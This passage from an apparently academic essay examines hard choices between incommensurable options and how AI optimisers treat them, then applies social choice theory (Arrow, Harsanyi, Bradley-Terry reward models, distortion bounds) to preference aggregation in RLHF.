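Some philosophers, including Donald Regan and Paul Forrester, think that one option is better or the two are equal, and the student just can't tell which. Chang replies with an example about a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. Someone may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what this person doesn't know, since people are normally the authority on how things taste to them.

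For careers, Chang has a more abstract argument. She imagines a legal career that pays so badly that it is worse than a career in philosophy, then raises the salary a dollar at a time until it is better. If a single dollar can't turn the worse career into the better one, there must be a salary at which the legal career is neither better nor worse. The careers can't be equal at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn the worse career into the better one after all. A defender of the ignorance view can consistently answer that one particular dollar does make the legal career better and nobody knows which, but this is hard to believe.

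If the student is struggling to choose because he doesn't know which option is better, an assistant that knew everything could tell him what to do. But his preferences may not show this, and an assistant that knew only his preferences would find a gap in his ranking.

Joseph Raz held that there may be no fact about which of two options is better. His example is a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. By his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two things are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not of equal value. Raz argues that incommensurable values lead to incommensurable reasons for action. The person would have good reasons for either career, and his will would have to decide between them. An AI assistant could tell him that either choice would be justified.

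Raz also thought that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. People are indignant if someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz held that they can have such a relationship only if they believe companionship and money are incommensurable. An assistant that put a price on a marriage would therefore have misunderstood it.

Chang agrees that none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equal) holds in hard cases, but argues that the options are still comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse in one respect than the last. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. If one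 small change can't make comparable artists incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument works only because "comparable" is vague, much as removing one grain at a time seems never to stop a heap from being a heap.

Parity matters in practice because, according to Chang, a person can create a new reason for one of the options by committing to it. The student can commit himself to his mother, which gives him a new reason to stay, or he can drift into one of the options without committing. A fully informed assistant might predict that he will commit to his mother, but on Chang's view the new reason wouldn't exist until he did, and the assistant couldn't commit on his behalf.

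In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome argues that the student's case is like asking whether a purplish red is redder than an orange. Some purplish reds are borderline cases, because "redder" has several precise meanings that fit its ordinary use about equally well. "Better" is vague in the same way. Some precise versions of it rank leaving above staying, and others do the reverse. An assistant could know how every version ranks the options, and it would then have nothing else to find out.

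Broome once based this view mainly on a general principle about comparisons, but he now accepts a counterexample to that principle and relies more on what the view implies about sequences of choices. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, constructs a model in which comparisons can be vague and some options are still incommensurable, so one can accept vagueness without accepting Broome's conclusion. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, objects that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, but not a choice between careers. This seems right about the student, who would learn nothing about what to do if someone proposed to use "better" so that it applied to staying.

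The accounts of Raz, Chang and Broome raise the same difficulty for the sufficiency claim. Even if the assistant knows everything about the student's ends, including that they don't determine a choice, the student still has to decide.

### How optimisers handle such choices

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, presented at the 2026 FAccT conference, Wang (2025) argues that current AI agents can't recognise incommensurable options because their designers build them to optimise. An agent with several goals usually either combines them into a weighted sum or looks for Pareto optimal options, meaning those that no alternative beats on one goal without doing worse on another.

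The planning software of a self-driving car typically scores each possible path with a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. At every time step, it takes the path with the best score. Engineers run test scenarios to find weights that make the car drive reliably. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

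Suppose the car is behind a cyclist. Waiting has a penalty of 1 for risk and 6 for delay, while overtaking has a penalty of 3 for risk and 2 for delay. If the engineers weight risk three times as heavily as delay, the total is 9 for waiting and 11 for overtaking, so the car waits. If they weight risk one and a half times as heavily, the totals are 7.5 and 6.5, so it overtakes. If they weight risk twice as heavily, both totals are 8. But a slight reduction in the delay from overtaking would break this tie, so the options are equal rather than incommensurable. The same is true of every tie between weighted sums, because using a weighted sum assumes a complete ranking.

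Wang's example of a Pareto method is a 2020 study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues on allocating donated livers in the United States. Sending livers further can get them to sicker patients in other regions, but transport costs more and the livers may deteriorate on the way. The study used historical records to simulate hundreds of versions of seven distribution schemes. One version ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital.

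Suppose one patient has an urgency score of 35 and is 500 miles from an available liver, and another has a score of 30 and is 50 miles from it. With a penalty of one point per 100 miles, the distant patient scores 30 and the nearby one 29.5. With a penalty of two points, the scores are 25 and 29, and the nearby patient gets the liver. Once someone has set the penalty, the rule ranks every patient.

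For each version of the penalty, Bertsimas and colleagues recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distances and how sick the recipients were. They then ruled out every version that another beat on some measures without doing worse on any, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. In this case the policymakers also have to weigh some patients against others, which would be difficult even if each patient's own preferences were complete.

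A Pareto method leaves options unranked, but it can't show why. Three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges are both Pareto optimal whether a person is exactly indifferent between the two bundles, finds them incommensurable, or clearly prefers one. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal if cake is one of the goals.

Weighted sums rank options that resist comparison, while Pareto methods fail to rank some options that can be compared. Other optimisers may still do better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that utilities made of several numbers, or of ranges, can represent incomplete preferences. Wang's argument applies to agents that use a single score or a Pareto test alone, and Wang's own proposal is a different kind of optimiser.

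Wang's argument is less convincing for language models. A language model can readily say that the student's choice is hard, but Wang replies that the model is playing the role of a decision-maker and isn't weighing goals of its own. That may be true, but it matters little to the owner of an agent that buys and sells without asking, as the Claude agents in Anthropic's market did. The agent still needs to notice when its owner has no preference. Wang doubts that choices alone can distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. An agent could at least rule out equality by slightly improving one option and checking whether its owner then prefers it, though an owner who was merely unsure might respond the same way as one with no preference.

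### Three problems for alignment

Wang derives three problems from this inability. In the blockage problem, no exact weights are correct, so developers who need exact weights can't align the agent. Suppose all experts in ethics agreed that efficiency and fairness both matter and that several ways of weighting them are acceptable. They would have no disagreement or uncertainty, yet an agent with one exact set of weights would treat a choice they all consider hard as settled. Only a few moral theories avoid this problem, such as pure utilitarianism or a theory that puts its principles in strict order of priority.

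The unreliability problem concerns training data. Suppose someone chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. They may prefer Lisbon, they may have picked it arbitrarily, or they may have formed a preference only after thinking longer. A system trained on the choice will record a preference for Lisbon in every case. Developers could let people label options as incommensurable, but Wang expects most people to confuse incommensurability with indifference or uncertainty. Experts might label more accurately, but they wouldn't be representative.

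The untrustworthiness problem seems the weakest. If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, people would have thought something was wrong with him, and Wang suggests they will be similarly suspicious of an agent that never finds a choice hard. But people have long relied on software that can't recognise hard choices, as Wang acknowledges. AI agents have broader tasks and less supervision than that software, which is a reason to worry about their mistakes whether or not they seem trustworthy.

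### Several rankings instead of one

Wang proposes giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If every model gives the options equal scores, the agent is indifferent. If the models' rankings differ, it treats the choice as hard. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who suggest that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. Wang hasn't built or tested such an agent.

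In the student's case, for example, suppose staying scores 8 for his mother and 0 for France. Leaving scores 2 for his mother by either route, and for France it scores 6 by the safe route and 5 by the dangerous one. Each model multiplies the score for France by its own weight and adds the score for his mother.

| Weight on France | Stay | Leave by safe route | Leave by dangerous route |
|---|---|---|---|
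| 0.8 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 1.1 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

The safe route ranks above the dangerous one in all three models, but the models differ on whether either route is better than staying. If a neighbour's help raised the value of staying to 8.5, the models would still differ, so the choice passes the small-improvement test.

The models can also rank some gambles between incommensurable options the same way. Suppose a traveller finds Lisbon and Barcelona incommensurable and can have one of two vouchers. If a coin lands heads, the first gives Lisbon and $10, and the second gives Barcelona. If it lands tails, the first gives Barcelona and $10, and the second gives Lisbon. However the coin lands, the traveller has no preference between the two prizes. But the first voucher offers the same chances of the same cities, plus $10. The philosopher Caspar Hare argued in 2010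 that people should choose the improved gamble in such cases. Each of Wang's models would give the first voucher a higher average score, whatever the model's weights.

The developers would still have to decide which weights to include. If they left out the model that gives France a weight of 0.8, the other two would agree on the safe route. The scores also don't show whether several weights are permissible or one is correct and nobody knows which. And an agent that acts only where its models agree still affects what happens where they don't, because the student stays at home if the assistant does nothing.

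### A sequence of choices

Broome describes how the student could end up worse off than he needed to be. On the first day he can stay or leave by the safe route, and he stays. By the second day the safe route has closed, so he can stay or leave by the dangerous route, and he leaves. Neither option he chose was worse than that day's alternative, yet he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.

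An agent that may take any option not worse than the alternatives can make the same mistake. The stamp collector with circular preferences prefers every swap that costs her money, but the student doesn't prefer either of his choices to the alternative, so he could have chosen differently both times.

Chang doesn't think such losses are always irrational. Someone might choose interior design over banking, and then leave design for the same banking job without its annual bonus. Chang regards the freedom to change direction, even at a loss, as the point of hard choices. The only condition is that the options be on a par each time, which limits the loss at each step but not the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who alternates between slightly worse legal careers and slightly worse musical ones could end up much worse off. A person may accept that loss for the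 sake of a new start, but an agent that spends its owner's money this way has wasted it.

Several rules would prevent the loss, at least sometimes:

- Keep to an earlier intention. On the first day the student intends to stay with his mother, and people usually carry out their intentions. But Broome thinks that he may rationally reconsider and leave, so this protection is weak.
- Commit to the option chosen. If the student's commitment makes staying better than both routes, he has a reason to refuse the dangerous one. But he may drift instead, or commit himself and still find the options incommensurable.
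- Use one set of weights throughout. Staying on the first day is right only with a weight of 0.8, and leaving on the second only with a weight of 1.5, so no model in the table endorses both choices. This always works, but it means ranking options that the person doesn't rank.
- Never take an option that is worse than one already turned down. The student turned down the safe route, so he can't take the dangerous one.

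The last rule seems best for an AI agent because it prevents the loss and leaves the ranking incomplete. But the agent has to remember what it has turned down, and it will treat two people with identical options differently if only one of them had a better offer the day before.

Broome supports his account by pointing out that no single set of weights justifies both of the student's choices. On every precise version of "better", at least one choice was wrong, so the student definitely made a mistake, though there may be no answer to which choice it was. The account is more useful for explaining the mistake than for deciding what to do. Broome denies that having stayed on the first day obliges the student to stay on the second.

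### Deciding for someone else

Chang has proposed that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and ask a person. This suits the student, because the choice is about his own life and he has time to think. When he asked Sartre for advice, Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose for himself. But a self-driving car is a poor fit for the proposal, since it would have to hand control to the driver again and again, sometimes in the middle of a manoeuvre. Wang therefore recommends looking for hard choices mainly where decisions are infrequent and not urgent.

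An agent could also choose at random. Wang thinks this is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but inappropriate for the student, while Chang thinks a coin toss leaves even a trivial hard choice unresolved. Random choices make losses over time more likely. If the student tossed a fair coin on both days, he would have a one in four chance of staying on the first day and taking the dangerous route on the second. He could avoid this by tossing once and keeping to the result.

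According to Wang, an agent resolves the choice only if it deliberates until it prefers one of the options, without learning anything new about them. Asking or tossing a coin does not count. People resolve such choices by reconsidering what matters to them. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its goals similarly, because people design the procedures that current systems use to modify their own objectives. Wang is also unsure that this ability would be desirable, since an agent that could rewrite its goals might stop sharing its owner's and would be harder to interpret.

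Even an AI that could do this safely would not have resolved the student's choice. It would have changed its own goals and might now prefer that he stay, but he would still have no preference. If it persuaded him, it would have helped create his new preference, and his earlier preferences wouldn't show that it should have persuaded him to stay rather than leave.

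## A language model trained on the comparisons of many people

A person with a complete ranking of options can choose the top one, but a group may have no top option even if every member's ranking is complete. Suppose a developer is training a language model to answer a question about a persistent headache, and knows exactly how three people rank three possible answers. Answer A reassures the user, answer B lists possible causes, and answer C recommends seeing a doctor.

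| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | A | B | C |
| Eli | B | C | A |
| Fay | C | A | B |

Dana and Fay prefer A to B, Dana and Eli prefer B to C, and Eli and Fay prefer C to A. Whichever answer the developer picks, two of the three people prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Studying the rankings more closely can't break this one, because each answer comes first once, second once and third once. Any rule that treats the people alike and the answers alike must therefore result in a tie.

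### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could meet a few modest conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their now standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
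- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails because it can rank the options in a cycle. Copying Dana's ranking every time meets every condition except non-dictatorship.

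Arrow's theorem may not apply to a developer who already knows everyone's rankings. Arrow required a method to work for every combination of rankings because he imagined people choosing the method before they knew anyone's preferences. A developer with complete knowledge has only one combination to deal with. The independence condition then rules nothing out either, because it compares a method's results for different sets of rankings. Economists later proved similar theorems for a single set of rankings, but these need a stronger condition, that the method use no information about the options except who prefers which.

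But escaping the theorem still leaves the developer without a way to choose a group ranking. Dana, Eli and Fay don't all rank any pair of answers in the same order, so every possible group ranking is compatible with weak Pareto. Their three rankings give the developer no reason to choose one group ranking over another.

Some disagreements are easier to combine into a ranking. Suppose the answers differed only in length, and each person liked answers less the further they were from that person's ideal length. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such people, majority voting always gives a ranking, with the median person's favourite at the top. Answers to a medical question differ in too many ways to safely assume that preferences follow this pattern.

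### Comparing one person's utilities with another's

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose the developer also knows everyone's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. In 1970, Sen extended Arrow's framework to include such numbers and showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if they can't be compared between people.

Suppose Gina values answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while Hugo values them at 0 and 1. The totals are 0.6 for A and 1.5 for B. But the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so the developer could multiply Gina's numbers by 20 without changing any of her preferences, even those between gambles. Her values would then be 12 and 10, and the totals would be 12 for A and 11 for B.

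The problem is general because of independence, which requires the method to compare two options using only people's utilities for those two. Changing the zero point and unit of a person's scale can turn those two utilities into any other two numbers in the same order. Only the order is meaningful, so the developer has no more usable information than the rankings in Arrow's theorem.

To add utilities, the developer needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more from something than another does. Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this view to economists such as Pareto and Lionel Robbins, and contrasts it with Sen's proposals to use comparable measures of welfare or of what people are able to do. Market bids measure everyone's wants in one unit, but they give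 more weight to wealthier people.

The developer could instead rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 for their worst answer to 1 for their best. This would give someone who hardly cares the same influence as someone whose health depends on the answer. It would also make the choice between A and B depend on which bad answers happened to be on the list.

Grades look more promising than rankings. If an odd number of people grade each answer "good", "acceptable" or "poor", the developer can rank the answers by their median grade, and this method satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But people have to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ without limit, grades carry no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

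### Harsanyi's weighted sum

By the 1950s many economists had given up adding utilities. Abram Bergson had recommended a "social welfare function" instead, which could take whatever form a person's ethical judgements favoured. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, that the choice is much narrower than this. Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his theorem with three conditions:

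- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If every person finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group's ranking does too, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the group's ranking.

It follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities represents the group's ranking:

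W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where every weight is positive.

Since the group's ranking satisfies the axioms, it has a utility function W. Two lotteries that give every person the same expected utility must be equally good for the group, so W depends only on the individual utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their utilities for those outcomes, and it must give the group the average of W for the same outcomes. W must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus an arbitrary constant.

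The theorem does not determine the weights. B is better overall if Gina's and Hugo's original numbers get equal weight, but A is better if Gina's weight is 20 times Hugo's. Both rankings meet all three conditions. Greaves writes the formula without weights, but this works only if each person's scale is chosen so that it already contains the weight.

In another of Harsanyi's arguments, an impartial observer has an equal chance of being each person, which seems to give everyone equal weight. The observer still has to decide whether it is worse to be Hugo with answer A or Gina with answer B, and neither Hugo's preferences nor Gina's settle that. John Rawls thought that people who didn't know who they would be should protect whoever is worst off instead of maximising average welfare.

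Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Suppose well-being has a natural scale, and two people each find 25 units for certain exactly as good as even chances of 0 and 100. Each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities for 0, 25 and 100 are then 0, 0.5 and 1. Giving each of them 25 units produces a total utility of 1, and so does giving one of them 100 and the other nothing. But total well-being is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second.

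Greaves replies that nobody had given "well-being" a precise scale before decision theory. People could say which of two lives went better, but the meaning of the word didn't determine whether the step from 0 to 25 was as large as the step from 25 to 100. Harsanyi was therefore free to use preferences between lotteries to make the idea precise, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word. That seems a good answer to Sen and Weymark. But Greaves is concerned with scales within one life and sets aside comparisons between people, so even if utility is exactly what utilitarians should add up, the developer still lacks the weights for different people's utilities.

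Critics have also questioned whether the group's ranking should satisfy the expected utility axioms. In Peter Diamond's example, two people need a treatment equally and only one can have it. If giving it to either is equally good, the axioms imply that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving it to one of them outright, but many people think the toss is fairer.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

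Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. If people disagree about the facts, even a unanimous preference can be a bad guide.

Suppose Gina and Hugo both want their town to build a bypass. Gina wants more visitors and is 90% sure the bypass will bring them. Hugo wants fewer visitors and is 90% sure it will reduce their number. More visitors would be worth 1 to Gina and −1 to Hugo, and fewer would be worth −1 to Gina and 1 to Hugo. Each would also pay 0.1 in tax. Each therefore expects a gain of 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7.

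Whichever of them is right, one will gain 0.9 and the other will lose 1.1. With equal weights, the total is certain to be −0.2. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argued that we should defer fully to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs.

An agent that knew only which projects people preferred would conclude that the two people agree completely about the bypass. It would see the problem only if it knew what each of them wants from the bypass separately from what each expects it to do. If it also knew how the bypass would affect traffic, it could tell which of them was mistaken. It would still have to decide whether to advise against a project that both had asked for.

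Comparisons of a model's answers mix tastes and beliefs in the same way. A rater who prefers the answer that recommends seeing a doctor about a headache may care more about caution than other raters do, or may think that headaches are more often dangerous.

### What a reward model does with disagreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers pool the comparisons of many raters and fit one reward model to all of them. This combines the raters' preferences, whether or not the developers have thought about how. They then train the language model on the rewards while keeping it from moving too far from its original behaviour. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) point out that such a procedure amounts to a voting rule even if its designers meant to stay neutral.

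The usual reward model follows a formula by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer z as

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the formula uses a single function r for everybody, it treats disagreement between raters as random error by one rater. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this imaginary rater a "mythical user".

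In the simplest setting, the developer knows how often each answer beats each other one and can give every answer whatever reward fits best. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the rewards then rank answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative. At the best fit, the share of wins that the formula predicts for each answer equals its actual share. The predicted share rises with the answer's reward, so answers with higher Borda scores get higher rewards.

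Suppose 60% of users are like Gina and prefer A to B, and 40% are like Hugo and prefer B to A. The developer adds answer C, a copy of B with a spelling mistake, and everyone ranks C just below B. Raters compare each pair of answers equally often and always choose the one they prefer.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
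| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to both other answers, but B gets the highest reward because it always beats C, its misspelt copy. Without C, A would win. A would also win if Hugo's group ranked C last, because its Borda score would rise to 0.80, though nobody would have changed their mind about A and B. Arrow's independence condition rules out such a change in the result. Near-copies are common because a language model can word the same answer in many ways.

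The last stage of training can magnify small differences in reward. If the original model gives A and B equally often and the developer multiplies the rewards by ten, B becomes about 20 times as likely as A.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these contests they win, and A comes first. Replacing the votes therefore changes the voting rule, even though it looks like data cleaning. Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable, including bland ones, over answers that some people love and others hate.

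A single reward can't represent a cycle. Dana, Eli and Fay favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two votes to one. To fit these votes, each answer's reward would have to exceed the next one's by ln 2, or about 0.69, all the way around the cycle. The three gaps would add up to 2.08, but gaps around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more detailed representation of answers can make this problem worse. A representation that doesn't distinguish A from C hides the cycle, but distinguishing them leaves more disagreements for the reward to fit. In the paper's experiments, the overall fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

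A reward model that has to score answers it has never seen can get a preference wrong even when everyone shares it. All its scores depend on the same parameters, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the freedom to adjust these to a limited budget. Comparisons that are more common, or between answers that differ more, have more influence on the adjustments, so the model can get small differences wrong. Earlier work had shown that a reward model can violate unanimous preferences when its rewards are a weighted sum of an answer's features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can also happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. Developers could avoid such failures by measuring them, since a unanimous preference that the reward model reverses is easy to find in the data.

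### Why noisy votes can be better than accurate ones

Without C, users choose between A and B. For Gina's group, 60% of users, A has a utility of 0.6 and B has 0.5. For Hugo's group, the other 40%, A has a utility of 0 and B has 1. The average utility is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36 for A and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70 for B. For the rest of this section, we assume that these utilities are comparable between people.

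With error-free votes, A wins by 60% to 40%. Now suppose that each user makes errors according to the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to that user's own utilities:

P(user prefers A) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B))).

The number β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. When β is close to zero they choose almost at random, and when it is very large they hardly ever make a mistake.

| β | Gina's group choosing A | Hugo's group choosing A | All users choosing A | Winner |
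|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2% | 0.7% | 37.6% | B |
| 50 | 99.3% | about 0% | 59.6% | A |
| Error-free | 100% | 0% | 60.0% | A |

The better answer wins when β is below about 16, where people make more mistakes. Gina's group barely cares which answer it gets, so at β = 5 its votes are split almost evenly and mostly cancel out. Hugo's group cares a great deal and almost always votes for B. A group's error rate therefore reflects how much it cares. Without errors, people who prefer A would always vote for it, whether the difference was 0.1 or 1.

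If the chance of choosing an answer rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, the vote shares would give the average difference exactly, and enough votes would always identify the best answer. The Bradley-Terry curve is nearly straight for small differences but flattens for large ones. Hugo's difference is ten times Gina's, but at β = 5 it moves his chance of choosing B only about four times as far from 50%. As β rises, the curve flattens at smaller differences.

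All of this assumes that everyone has the same β. Suppose Hugo's group is in a hurry and has a β of 0.5, while Gina's group still has a β of 5. Hugo's group now chooses A 37.8% of the time, and A wins with 52.4% of all votes, although nobody's utilities have changed. Assuming a common β is itself an interpersonal comparison, because it treats equal consistency as a sign of equal strength of preference. Under this assumption, people who are careless or find the questions hard to read lose influence.

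### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. Choosing A in the example gives a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or 1.94. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users have the same β.

They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

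(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

This is about 2.5 for β = 5 and 25 for β = 50. Unlimited numbers of users don't help.

For example, suppose β is 5 and one of many answers is special. About 20% of users value the special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. In a vote between the special answer and any other, the strong preferences of the 20% exactly balance the weak preferences of the 80%, so each answer gets half the votes. Votes between two ordinary answers are also even. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the ordinary ones 0.08, but because every comparison splits evenly, no method can find the special answer except by luck.

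With two or more comparisons from each user, a method could detect that the same people keep choosing the special answer. But the lower bound still applies to methods that give little or no probability to an answer that loses to every other answer in a majority vote. This property sounds sensible, and standard RLHF has it.

The bounds for particular methods, when β is large, are roughly as follows.

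| | Model free to change | Model kept close to its original version |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | β/2 | β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Standard RLHF | Between β and β²/4 | At least exponential in β |

Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time, and it does this without using a reward. For Dana, Eli and Fay, this means giving each of the three answers a third of the time.

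The exponential loss in standard RLHF comes from an extreme case with three answers, a, b and c. Nearly everyone likes c best, finds answer a slightly useful and has no use for b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Most comparisons involve c, which usually beats both others, and the few votes b gets from its supporters are enough to give it a higher reward than a. If the original model almost never gives c and has to stay close to its old behaviour, training makes it give b. If developers choose the pairs less independently, the loss can be unbounded for a given β.

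One of the three researchers later helped to soften this result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues), which analyses a version of RLHF that limits how large rewards can become. The paper concludes that RLHF comes close to the best possible average when raters compare the kinds of answers that the original model gives. If they compare other kinds, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The loss can't vanish for every population, because the β/2 bound covers any method with one comparison per user. But the paper's findings suggest that the exponential case reflects badly chosen training data more than disagreement between users.

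### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to ask each person more questions. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can reveal the different types of rater, under some assumptions about how their preferences are structured. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), however, cites a result that identifying the types requires rankings of three or more answers. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how much they care. These methods require more work from raters, and the developer has to keep each person's answers together instead of pooling them anonymously. The training method also has to use the extra information, which standard RLHF doesn't.

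Halpern and colleagues describe a method for handling near-copies. It gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, so rewording B many times hardly changes the rewards. Someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest choosing the training comparisons more evenly so that the reward model respects unanimous preferences, but they prove that this works only in an idealised setting with simple rewards.

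Nash learning has the best guarantee for average utility and handles cycles, but its guarantee applies only to the population as a whole. With two answers, it picks the one with more votes, so at β = 50 it gives everyone A, which is worth nothing to Hugo's group. When there is a cycle, a person who asks twice may get different advice.

A model that can tell users apart can give them different answers. If it gave A to Gina's group and B to Hugo's, average utility would be 0.76, higher than with any single answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that achieves the β/2 bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for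 ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are small, which suggests that typical losses, at least for coffee, are far below the worst case.

This method requires the developer to know which groups users belong to, and it gains nothing in the worst case if membership is unrelated to what people want. It also can't help when the same decision applies to everyone. The model can recommend different coffees to Gina and Hugo, but a decision about whether to build a bypass in their town applies to them both.

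For shared decisions, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating each person's preferences separately and then choosing openly how to combine them. A developer can set a weight for each person, or limit how much any person or group may lose. In the example, a rule that nobody may get less than 0.3 would exclude A. The paper justifies the weighted sum with Harsanyi's theorem, and both take the weights as given.

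People who know how the developer will combine their preferences may exaggerate them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that choosing one person at random and following that person's preferences removes the incentive to exaggerate. With Gina's and Hugo's groups, this method would select A 60% of the time and B 40%, for an average utility of about 0.50, which is 0.20 lower than always giving B. One person with unusual views would also sometimes decide for everyone.

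### What more data would settle

More comparisons would correct errors that come from small samples, and repeated comparisons by the same person would show the relative strength of that person's preferences. Gölz and colleagues note that if a developer could ask one user about each pair many times, the Bradley-Terry formula would recover that user's utilities apart from a constant, which doesn't matter because it raises every answer's total equally. More information about traffic would settle the factual dispute about the bypass. But comparisons show only which answers people approve of, and people can approve of an answer that does them no good.

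No number of comparisons would reveal each person's β, because the formula always multiplies β by a difference in utility. A careless person with a difference of 1 and a β of 0.5 is just as likely to make each choice as a careful person with a difference of 0.1 and a β of 5. The developer could estimate the product precisely and still not know which person cares more. Other evidence, such as response times, might separate β from the difference in utility, but only if someone first decides that the same delay means the same strength of preference in different people.

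The developer also has to choose what to maximise. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. Both answers have the same average utility, but if the developer multiplies utilities instead of adding them, the first is better, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. The utilities in this example are complete and error-free, so the choice between adding and multiplying is a moral one. Choosing whose preferences to include is also a moral decision, and most of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed did not state their choice.

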